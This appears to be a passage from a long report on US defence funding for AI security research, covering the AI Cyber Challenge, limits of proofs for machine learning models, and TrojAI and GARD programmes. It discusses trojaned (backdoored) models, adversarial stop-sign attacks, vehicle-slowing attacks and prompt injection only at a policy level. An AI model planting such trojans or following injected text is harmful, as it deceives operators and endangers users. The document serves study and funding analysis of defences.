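Finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software. Seven months after the final, those systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had shut down. Each team had also built its own version of the same basic machinery, so nobody could easily combine one team's flaw-finder with another's repair tool.

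Chin and colleagues were promoting their own solution, a common framework called OSS-CRS, and their verdict is a little harsh. On the day of the results, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) had announced a version of the company's system that could run on an ordinary laptop. Still, the general complaint seems fair, since only about half the teams offered a way to run their systems locally.

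The tools have done better since then. Woeste reports that one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and developers have repaired 36 of them. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find another 25, and developers have repaired nine. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took in OSS-CRS in April 2026.

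### No specification for a stop sign

A system in the AI Cyber Challenge could check much of its own work, because a program either crashes on a given input or doesn't. Machine learning has no equally simple test. Suppose an engineer wants to prove this about a sign reader f:

for every image x that shows a stop sign, f(x) = "stop".

A computer can check what f returns, but it has no definition of "shows a stop sign". To supply one, the engineer would need another sign reader that recognises stop signs in every image, and the proof would then show only that the two sign readers agree.

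Researchers avoid the problem by proving something narrower. Certified defences, for example, cover only small changes to photographs that people have already labelled. An engineer could write a program that draws stop signs at every angle and distance, and try to prove that the model classifies all the drawings correctly. That would be a stronger result, but it would cover mud, snow and stickers only if the program drew them.

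Claude might make it practical to prove properties of much larger models, but someone would still have to decide which properties to prove.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem, because most programs have no complete specification either. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI coding tools and had experts review the repairs that passed every automatic check. Between 38 and 46 per cent of those repairs were wrong. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Whether a crash is a flaw can also depend on what a program's developers have promised. The developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users to expect errors of any kind, so they don't treat many crashes as security flaws. A programmer can usually settle such questions by reading the code and asking its developers, but a model's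 parameters contain no readable rule to compare with what anyone intended.

The difficulty also varies between models. A model that controls a pump receives pressures and temperatures, so an engineer can write the rule "never open the valve above 10 bar" and try to prove that the model obeys it. Many models in power stations and water works may take similar inputs, which makes proofs more promising there than in road vehicles. Such a proof would rule out one dangerous action but would not show that the pump was running well.

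The HACMS approach could also be used to apply proofs without specifying the model's task. The untrusted component in the helicopter test was a camera program, and engineers could put a machine learning model in the same kind of compartment. The proof would then show that the model can't reach the steering directly, whatever an attacker has done to it. In its final phase, HACMS added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area.

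This kind of protection can't prevent harm caused through the outputs a model is supposed to produce. Klein and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the camera compartment can still send false data through the permitted channel, so the receiving software must check it. A geofence can check position because a boundary on a map is easy to define. A similar check can't detect that a model has missed a stop sign unless the vehicle has another source of information about the sign. An attack of the kind SABER tests, which slows a vehicle without taking it off its route, would also pass a geofence check.

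### Prizes, contracts and the final user

Public research on secure software has reached users at very different speeds. Data61's team published the seL4 proof in 2009. A helicopter flew with seL4 in 2017, and in 2025 DARPA was still trying to persuade the Pentagon to use such methods widely. The AI Cyber Challenge's tools, by contrast, led to dozens of repairs soon after the final. The main reason is probably that a manufacturer must redesign part of its product to adopt seL4, while a developer who receives a report of a flaw, with an input that triggers it and a short repair, may need only an afternoon to fix it.

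HACMS needed a military buyer willing to pay more for a proof, while the AI Cyber Challenge served volunteers and small teams who pay nothing. Those developers may not welcome the help. Chin and colleagues report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Outside engineers confirmed each flaw from the contest before telling the developers.

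The Pentagon's testers adopted GARD's testing tools fairly quickly because they could add the tools to a kit without changing any weapon. A better defence for a model is harder to adopt because, like seL4, it requires changing the product. A warning that a model has a weakness is also less useful than a bug report because it rarely comes with a fix.

DARPA mostly used contracts for research on machine learning security and prizes for automated repair. A prize lets a sponsor pay for results without choosing the best approach in advance. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams in the 2025 final, came fourth with a system whose code was more than 90 per cent AI-written. A panel reviewing proposals in 2023 might well have rejected that plan. But prizes also led seven teams to build the same components separately, and the results don't show which of their techniques worked best. Under a contract,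 a manager can require teams to share components, as the HACMS teams did.

A prize also needs a quick and reliable way to score entries. TrojAI had one, because its testers knew which models contained trojans. A contest in defending models against altered images would be harder to judge, because entries would have to be tested against new attacks. The 2016 contest is a better template for this than the 2025 one. Each team could protect its own model and attack the others', with agreed limits on the size of any sticker used in an attack.

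## How the funding changes what researchers study

A research sponsor can fund work that scientists would have done anyway, or it can change what they study. A list of funded papers can't show which happened. Suppose a team devotes 10 per cent of its papers to trojans before it wins a contract and 50 per cent afterwards. If similar teams without a contract go from 10 to 35 per cent over the same years, the contract accounts for about 15 percentage points of the rise, and the other 25 would probably have come without it.

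Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for machine learning security. Indirect evidence comes from the programmes' rules, the history of other fields that the American military funded, and counts of papers.

### From the contract to the laboratory

Sponsors influence research most directly through scope clauses, which exclude work they won't fund. TrojAI's managers excluded the search for poisoned training data, and GARD's managers excluded new attacks. Each exclusion applies only to work under that contract, so a professor with a second grant can still work on the excluded topics.

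Scores and deadlines affect smaller choices. TrojAI's time limit for scanning object detection models pushed the Purdue team to develop a much faster method. An academic who only wanted to publish might have settled for a slow one. TrojAI's contests also encouraged teams to tailor their detectors to one round's models, which was much less useful.

Shared data and software also reach researchers the sponsor doesn't fund. A doctoral student without a grant can download thousands of models that TrojAI's testers have already labelled as clean or trojaned, which avoids the large amount of computing needed to train a similar collection. DARPA intended this effect when it released GARD's tools in 2021 to "jump-start" a community. But free data may lead researchers to study the problem it covers instead of the one that matters most. For example, many of TrojAI's early models had simple triggers,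 so a detector developed on them may be good mainly at finding simple triggers.

Publication rules help determine who does the research. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, says that the US government should leave fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish, unrestricted as far as possible and use classification when it needs to keep results secret. US export rules make a similar exception. Universities rely on it because showing controlled technology to a student on a foreign visa can count as an export, even inside the United States. A university that lets a sponsor block publication can lose the exception, so many refuse such terms.

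DARPA expected no publication limits on GARD, and Draper told the Open Source Initiative that universities did most of the work. Bastian restricted SABER to American organisations that can handle classified information, and all three of its known contracts went to companies. Besides limiting what the public can read, the move from open to secret research shifted the work to engineers who have less reason to turn a surprising result into a new line of published research. AI Forge falls in between, because it funds universities but expects to exclude key researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

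Funding probably has its slowest and longest-lasting effect through the training of students. Of the 33 performers who co-wrote TrojAI's final report, 26 listed a university affiliation. A doctorate takes about as long as a programme, so a student who joins at the start may write a whole thesis on trojans and then, after the contract ends, teach the subject or work on it at a company. But the student may have chosen the laboratory because they were already interested in trojans, in which case the programme funded that interest but did not create it.

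### Military money and American physics

Since Paul Forman's 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics", historians have argued about whether military money redirected American physics. By Forman's figures, which Kaiser (2020) gives in *Cold War Classroom*, the military supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Forman claimed that this money drew physicists away from understanding nature and towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, such as the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. He also claimed that the physicists believed throughout that they were choosing their own problems.

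Daniel Kevles accepted that the military was the main patron but disagreed about the result. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he argued that American physics flourished, both in particle physics and in fields with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. In his view, the money made physics more diverse. He also doubted that there was a "true" physics that the money could have led researchers away from.

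Later research complicates Forman's contrast between devices and fundamental questions. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), by the historian Joan Bromberg, follows Marlan Scully, a physicist in the fields that Forman's supporters use as their main example. Scully worked on applied problems and the foundations of quantum physics simultaneously, and each helped the other. One career can't refute a claim about a whole discipline, but it shows that building devices needn't crowd out fundamental work. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes an argument by Benjamin Wilson that nonlinear optics, a branch of physics, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. If Wilson is right, the military greatly changed what physicists studied and led them to a subject of lasting scientific value.

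The two sides agree about most of the facts but disagree about what physicists would have studied with money from other sources. Nobody could observe this because few other funders rivaled the military.

Paul Edwards's history of Cold War computing, *The Closed World* (1996), describes how the military and the engineers it funded influenced each other. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began the Whirlwind computer in the 1940s as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. Its costs soared and the Navy lost patience. The engineers, led by Jay Forrester, had meanwhile been proposing other military uses for a fast digital computer, and the Air Force took the machine on for air defence. Edwards uses the term "mutual orientation" for this process, in which the engineers shaped what the military wanted from computers and then built it.

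Donald MacKenzie found that funding had a stronger influence on research into formal proofs about software. *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) describes how the NSA and other defence bodies supported much of the early American work because they wanted computers that could safely hold secrets at several classification levels. The Pentagon's 1983 criteria for secure computers, known as the "Orange Book", required formal methods for the highest rating, so researchers spent years working on proofs that secret information couldn't leak to users without clearance. Banks and manufacturers generally worried more about someone altering their records than about leaks.

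DARPA's work on machine learning security resembles the Whirlwind story more than Forman's. People who receive such money, or whose colleagues do, help write the solicitations. Draper was a computer vision academic before he ran GARD, and DARPA agreed on AI Forge's first research problems with eight AI companies. The field also has far more patrons than physics had in 1954, as the acknowledgements in its early papers show. With so many patrons, any one of them has much less power to set the field's direction, because researchers who dislike its terms can go elsewhere.

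### The price of a new direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. It uses records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which lets scientists propose their own topics but also publishes calls for research on particular subjects. According to ACSH, an American science advocacy group, the study covered 2002 to 2009, and a typical grant under one of these calls was worth $2 million to $3 million over four years.

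Myers scored how closely each scientist's earlier work matched each funding call. Scientists whose work is far from a call need a bigger reward to apply than those whose work is close, and the size of the extra reward gives the price of changing direction. The calculation also has to allow for competition, because scientists may avoid a generous call if they expect many others to apply.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Those two figures imply a rise from about $330,000 a year to $1.33 million. The published abstract describes the required funding only as substantial.

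Targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued them. But then part of what looks like successful steering is selection, where better scientists applied and nobody's work changed very much. Myers (2019) adds in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that almost no major funder explicitly pays for scientists to change subjects. Grants are for doing research and writing papers, so a laboratory has to cover the cost of learning a new subject itself.

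If GARD's 15 or so partners had split the $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 equally, each would have received about $670,000. If the NIH price applied to computer science, that wouldn't be enough to shift even one scientist's research on each team by one standard deviation. In that case, GARD would mostly have hired people who already worked on deceiving models or on a closely related problem.

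Getting researchers to change subject probably costs less in machine learning than in biology. A biologist may need new equipment and years of new samples, while a computer scientist can often start with public code and rented computers. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that English-language research on large language models grew by 886 per cent between 2019 and 2024, with more than 130,000 articles published over the period. No targeted programme could have paid for more than a small part of that work, so machine learning researchers evidently change subject quickly when a new technology looks promising.

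A defence agency may draw more researchers per dollar than it would in biology, but other attractions, such as a company's new model or a fashionable conference topic, also draw them more easily. The agency may therefore lose them as soon as the contract ends.

### Papers before and after 2019

The field was already growing fast when the programmes began. DARPA called it a "rapidly proliferating field of research" in GARD's programme summary. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who broke many published defences, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples. He put the total at more than 1,000 on a page last updated in November 2019, the month before GARD's research was due to start (Carlini, 2018). Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* reports a security company's broader count of over 1,500 papers on AI security in 2019 alone.

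Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Researchers at Waseda, in Tokyo, have continued it with a program that picks out similar papers, and had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026. More than nine-tenths of the papers may therefore date from after the start of GARD, but this is weak evidence of GARD's influence, because the growth began before GARD and AI research in general also grew quickly.

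Comparing countries is more informative. ETO's Research Almanac counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning by the country of the authors' employers. The growth figures compare 2019 with 2024.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of all articles | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 27% | 32% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 18% | 26% |
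| India | 3,848 | 395% | 12% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 4% | 7% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 3% | 4% |

GARD and TrojAI funded mostly American teams during almost exactly these years. If the programs had greatly increased the amount of research, American output should have risen faster than output elsewhere, but it fell slightly while China's doubled.

These figures can be read in other ways. American output might have fallen further without the programmes, or American researchers might have moved to the safety of language models, which the Almanac may classify under another heading. China's government also pays for much of the country's science and may have its own reasons to support this subject, so China doesn't show what happens without funding. American papers have more influence than their number suggests, averaging 43 citations each against 26 for Chinese ones. The programmes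 could have improved the quality of American research or changed its topics without adding to the total. But the figures count against the idea that American defence money caused the field's worldwide growth.

The budgets suggest the same conclusion. DARPA (2019) requested between $13 million and $22.5 million for each of eight cybersecurity and network programmes in fiscal 2020, including $22 million for one on restarting the power grid after a cyberattack. GARD's $10 million request for 2024 was smaller than any of these, though it was for the programme's last year, when costs often fall. DARPA doesn't appear to have published a total for GARD, and TrojAI's cost is harder to find because the government publishes only totals for its intelligence budget.

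The Almanac's country shares imply a world total of about 33,000 articles over the six years, or 5,500 a year, of which about 1,000 had an American author. If every $100,000 of GARD's money produced one paper, an assumed but not unreasonable rate, $10 million would pay for 100 papers a year, a tenth of the American total and less than 2 per cent of the world's.

Neither the Almanac nor Carlini's list records who funded each paper, so neither shows what share of papers acknowledges defence money. Even that share would combine papers whose topics were influenced by the funding with papers it only supported, because a professor with three grants commonly thanks all three sponsors in every paper.

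The NSF's contribution is also hard to isolate because its main security programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, covers many topics, from encryption to privacy, and machine learning security is only one of them. NSF's *EAGER* records one grant that is clearly for machine learning security. The grant gave $250,000 to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a workshop and a paper towards a research agenda for securing AI.

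Civilian sponsors can also steer research, and the NSF did so more forcefully in 2025. In April it announced that it would no longer prioritise some subjects, including research on misinformation, and it cancelled many existing grants. The White House then asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress refused most of the cut.

Instability at the NSF could also give defence agencies more influence even if their budgets don't grow. Suppose a laboratory gets $600,000 a year from the NSF and $300,000 from DARPA. If it loses half its NSF money, DARPA's share of its income rises from a third to a half, and the professor who runs it will find it harder to turn down DARPA's next solicitation.

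### Matheny's 1 per cent

The best-known figure about this spending came from Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. He told a conference in September 2019 that less than 1 per cent of AI research and development money went to AI security. Strout reported the remark without a source, a year or a total. Matheny may have relied on unpublished knowledge of government budgets, but outsiders cannot check the figure. He also had some interest in the answer, because he had led the agency behind TrojAI.

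How much money 1 per cent represents depends on the total used. The Hill's *Why we need to invest more in AI* gives the federal request for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020 as $973 million. One per cent of that is $9.7 million, about the size of GARD's later request. A couple of programmes that size would have taken the government past 1 per cent if its total had included them. Matheny's statement could therefore have been true of federal spending in 2019 and out of date a year later.

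The result is very different if the total includes companies. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts private investment in American AI at over $109 billion in 2024, and 1 per cent of that is about $1.1 billion. Much of that investment goes on data centres and staff rather than research spending, but GARD, TrojAI and SABER together would still fall far short of $1.1 billion in a year. Companies don't publish what they spend on protecting their models, so it is unknown whether they made up the difference.

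Newer estimates count papers instead of money. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* looked for groups of papers that cite one another. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it found a little over 15,000 papers on AI safety out of more than 1.9 million on AI, or 0.8 per cent. That total isn't directly comparable with Matheny's because it includes research on interpretability, on teaching models what people want, and on failures that no attacker caused, but leaves out security papers outside the eight groups CSET chose.

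The Almanac's figures give a higher share. ETO reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 per cent of all AI research, which implies a total of about two million. The 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning would then be about 1.7 per cent of the total.

The field's share of money is probably lower than its share of papers, because a graduate student can study evasion attacks on one computer while a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model. Matheny's figure is therefore plausible if it covers private spending. But a low share of AI spending doesn't show that the field has too little money. An extra $10 million is worth spending on it if that would prevent more harm than spending the same sum elsewhere.

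### Companies and the models they release

Companies have more money than the government and also decide which models outsiders can study. According to CSIS, the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, about 3 per cent of private investment the year before. In *Winning the Technology Competition* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence complained that "commercial agendas are dictating the future of AI". The commission wanted non-defence research spending to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that a few companies still dominate both the largest models and the computing behind them.

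A company's decision changed what the government's TrojAI programme could study. Reese and colleagues explain that work on large language models could begin only after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. IARPA had the money and the interest, but it needed models whose parameters its teams could inspect. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 without its parameters, so TrojAI's detectors couldn't examine it. University researchers have the same problem with closed models.

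Companies publish only a small part of the research on attacking and defending models. The ten most productive in the Almanac account for 836 articles, about 2.5 per cent of the total, and the true number may be smaller because of joint papers. Microsoft leads with 140. Company papers do attract attention, with Microsoft's averaging about 84 citations and Nvidia's 239. State Grid, the Chinese power company, is ninth with 36 articles, which suggests that at least one very large operator of critical infrastructure takes the subject seriously.

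Draper told the Open Source Initiative that Silicon Valley had done only limited work on defences because most of its AI products weren't safety-critical, and a bad film recommendation hurts nobody. This explanation became less convincing when companies began selling agents that read untrusted web pages and act on a customer's behalf. Prompt injection directly threatens those products, so their makers have a commercial reason to study it and would do so even without a DARPA programme.

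Public money can accomplish more where companies lack a product or a reason to publish. Few companies would pay to attack the Army's self-driving vehicles on rough ground, and none could do it without the Army's permission, so SABER has almost certainly led to work that would not otherwise have happened. The case for TrojAI is nearly as strong, since no company had an obvious motive to train thousands of sabotaged models and give them away. The case for GARD is weaker, because many people were already studying altered images and IBM had already created ART. GARD's clearest addition was the Armory testbed, which individual researchers had little incentive to build.

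Companies also take part in the programmes, which makes the two influences harder to separate. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead a GARD team with Georgia Tech in a four-year project worth several million dollars. That is a trivial sum for a company of Intel's size, and the project may have attracted it more as a way to work with university researchers and military customers. Intel might have funded similar research itself, but would have had less reason to submit the results to outside tests.

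### Records that would settle the question

The rejected proposals that DARPA and IARPA already have on file are the most useful evidence of how funding changes what researchers study. In most competitions some teams barely win and others barely lose, and the two groups should be alike in ability and interests. If the winners moved much further towards the programme's topics than the losers over the next five years, the contract probably caused the difference. If the losers did much the same work with other money, the agency mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway.

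SABER's 51 bids alone would be too few for a reliable answer, and much of the winners' work would be secret. Combining GARD, TrojAI and several similar programmes would help. The analysis would also need each team's yearly payments, since a large contract should have more effect than a small one. It would also need a measure of how close each team's earlier papers were to the solicitation, like the one Myers used for medical research. The appendix of publications in TrojAI's final report would be a starting point for tracing what its teams wrote.

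The agencies could keep the proposals private, since losing bidders might not want anyone to read their ideas, and release only the bidders' names, the reviewers' scores and the decisions, perhaps ten years after each competition. That would be enough to compare the public papers of winning and losing bidders.
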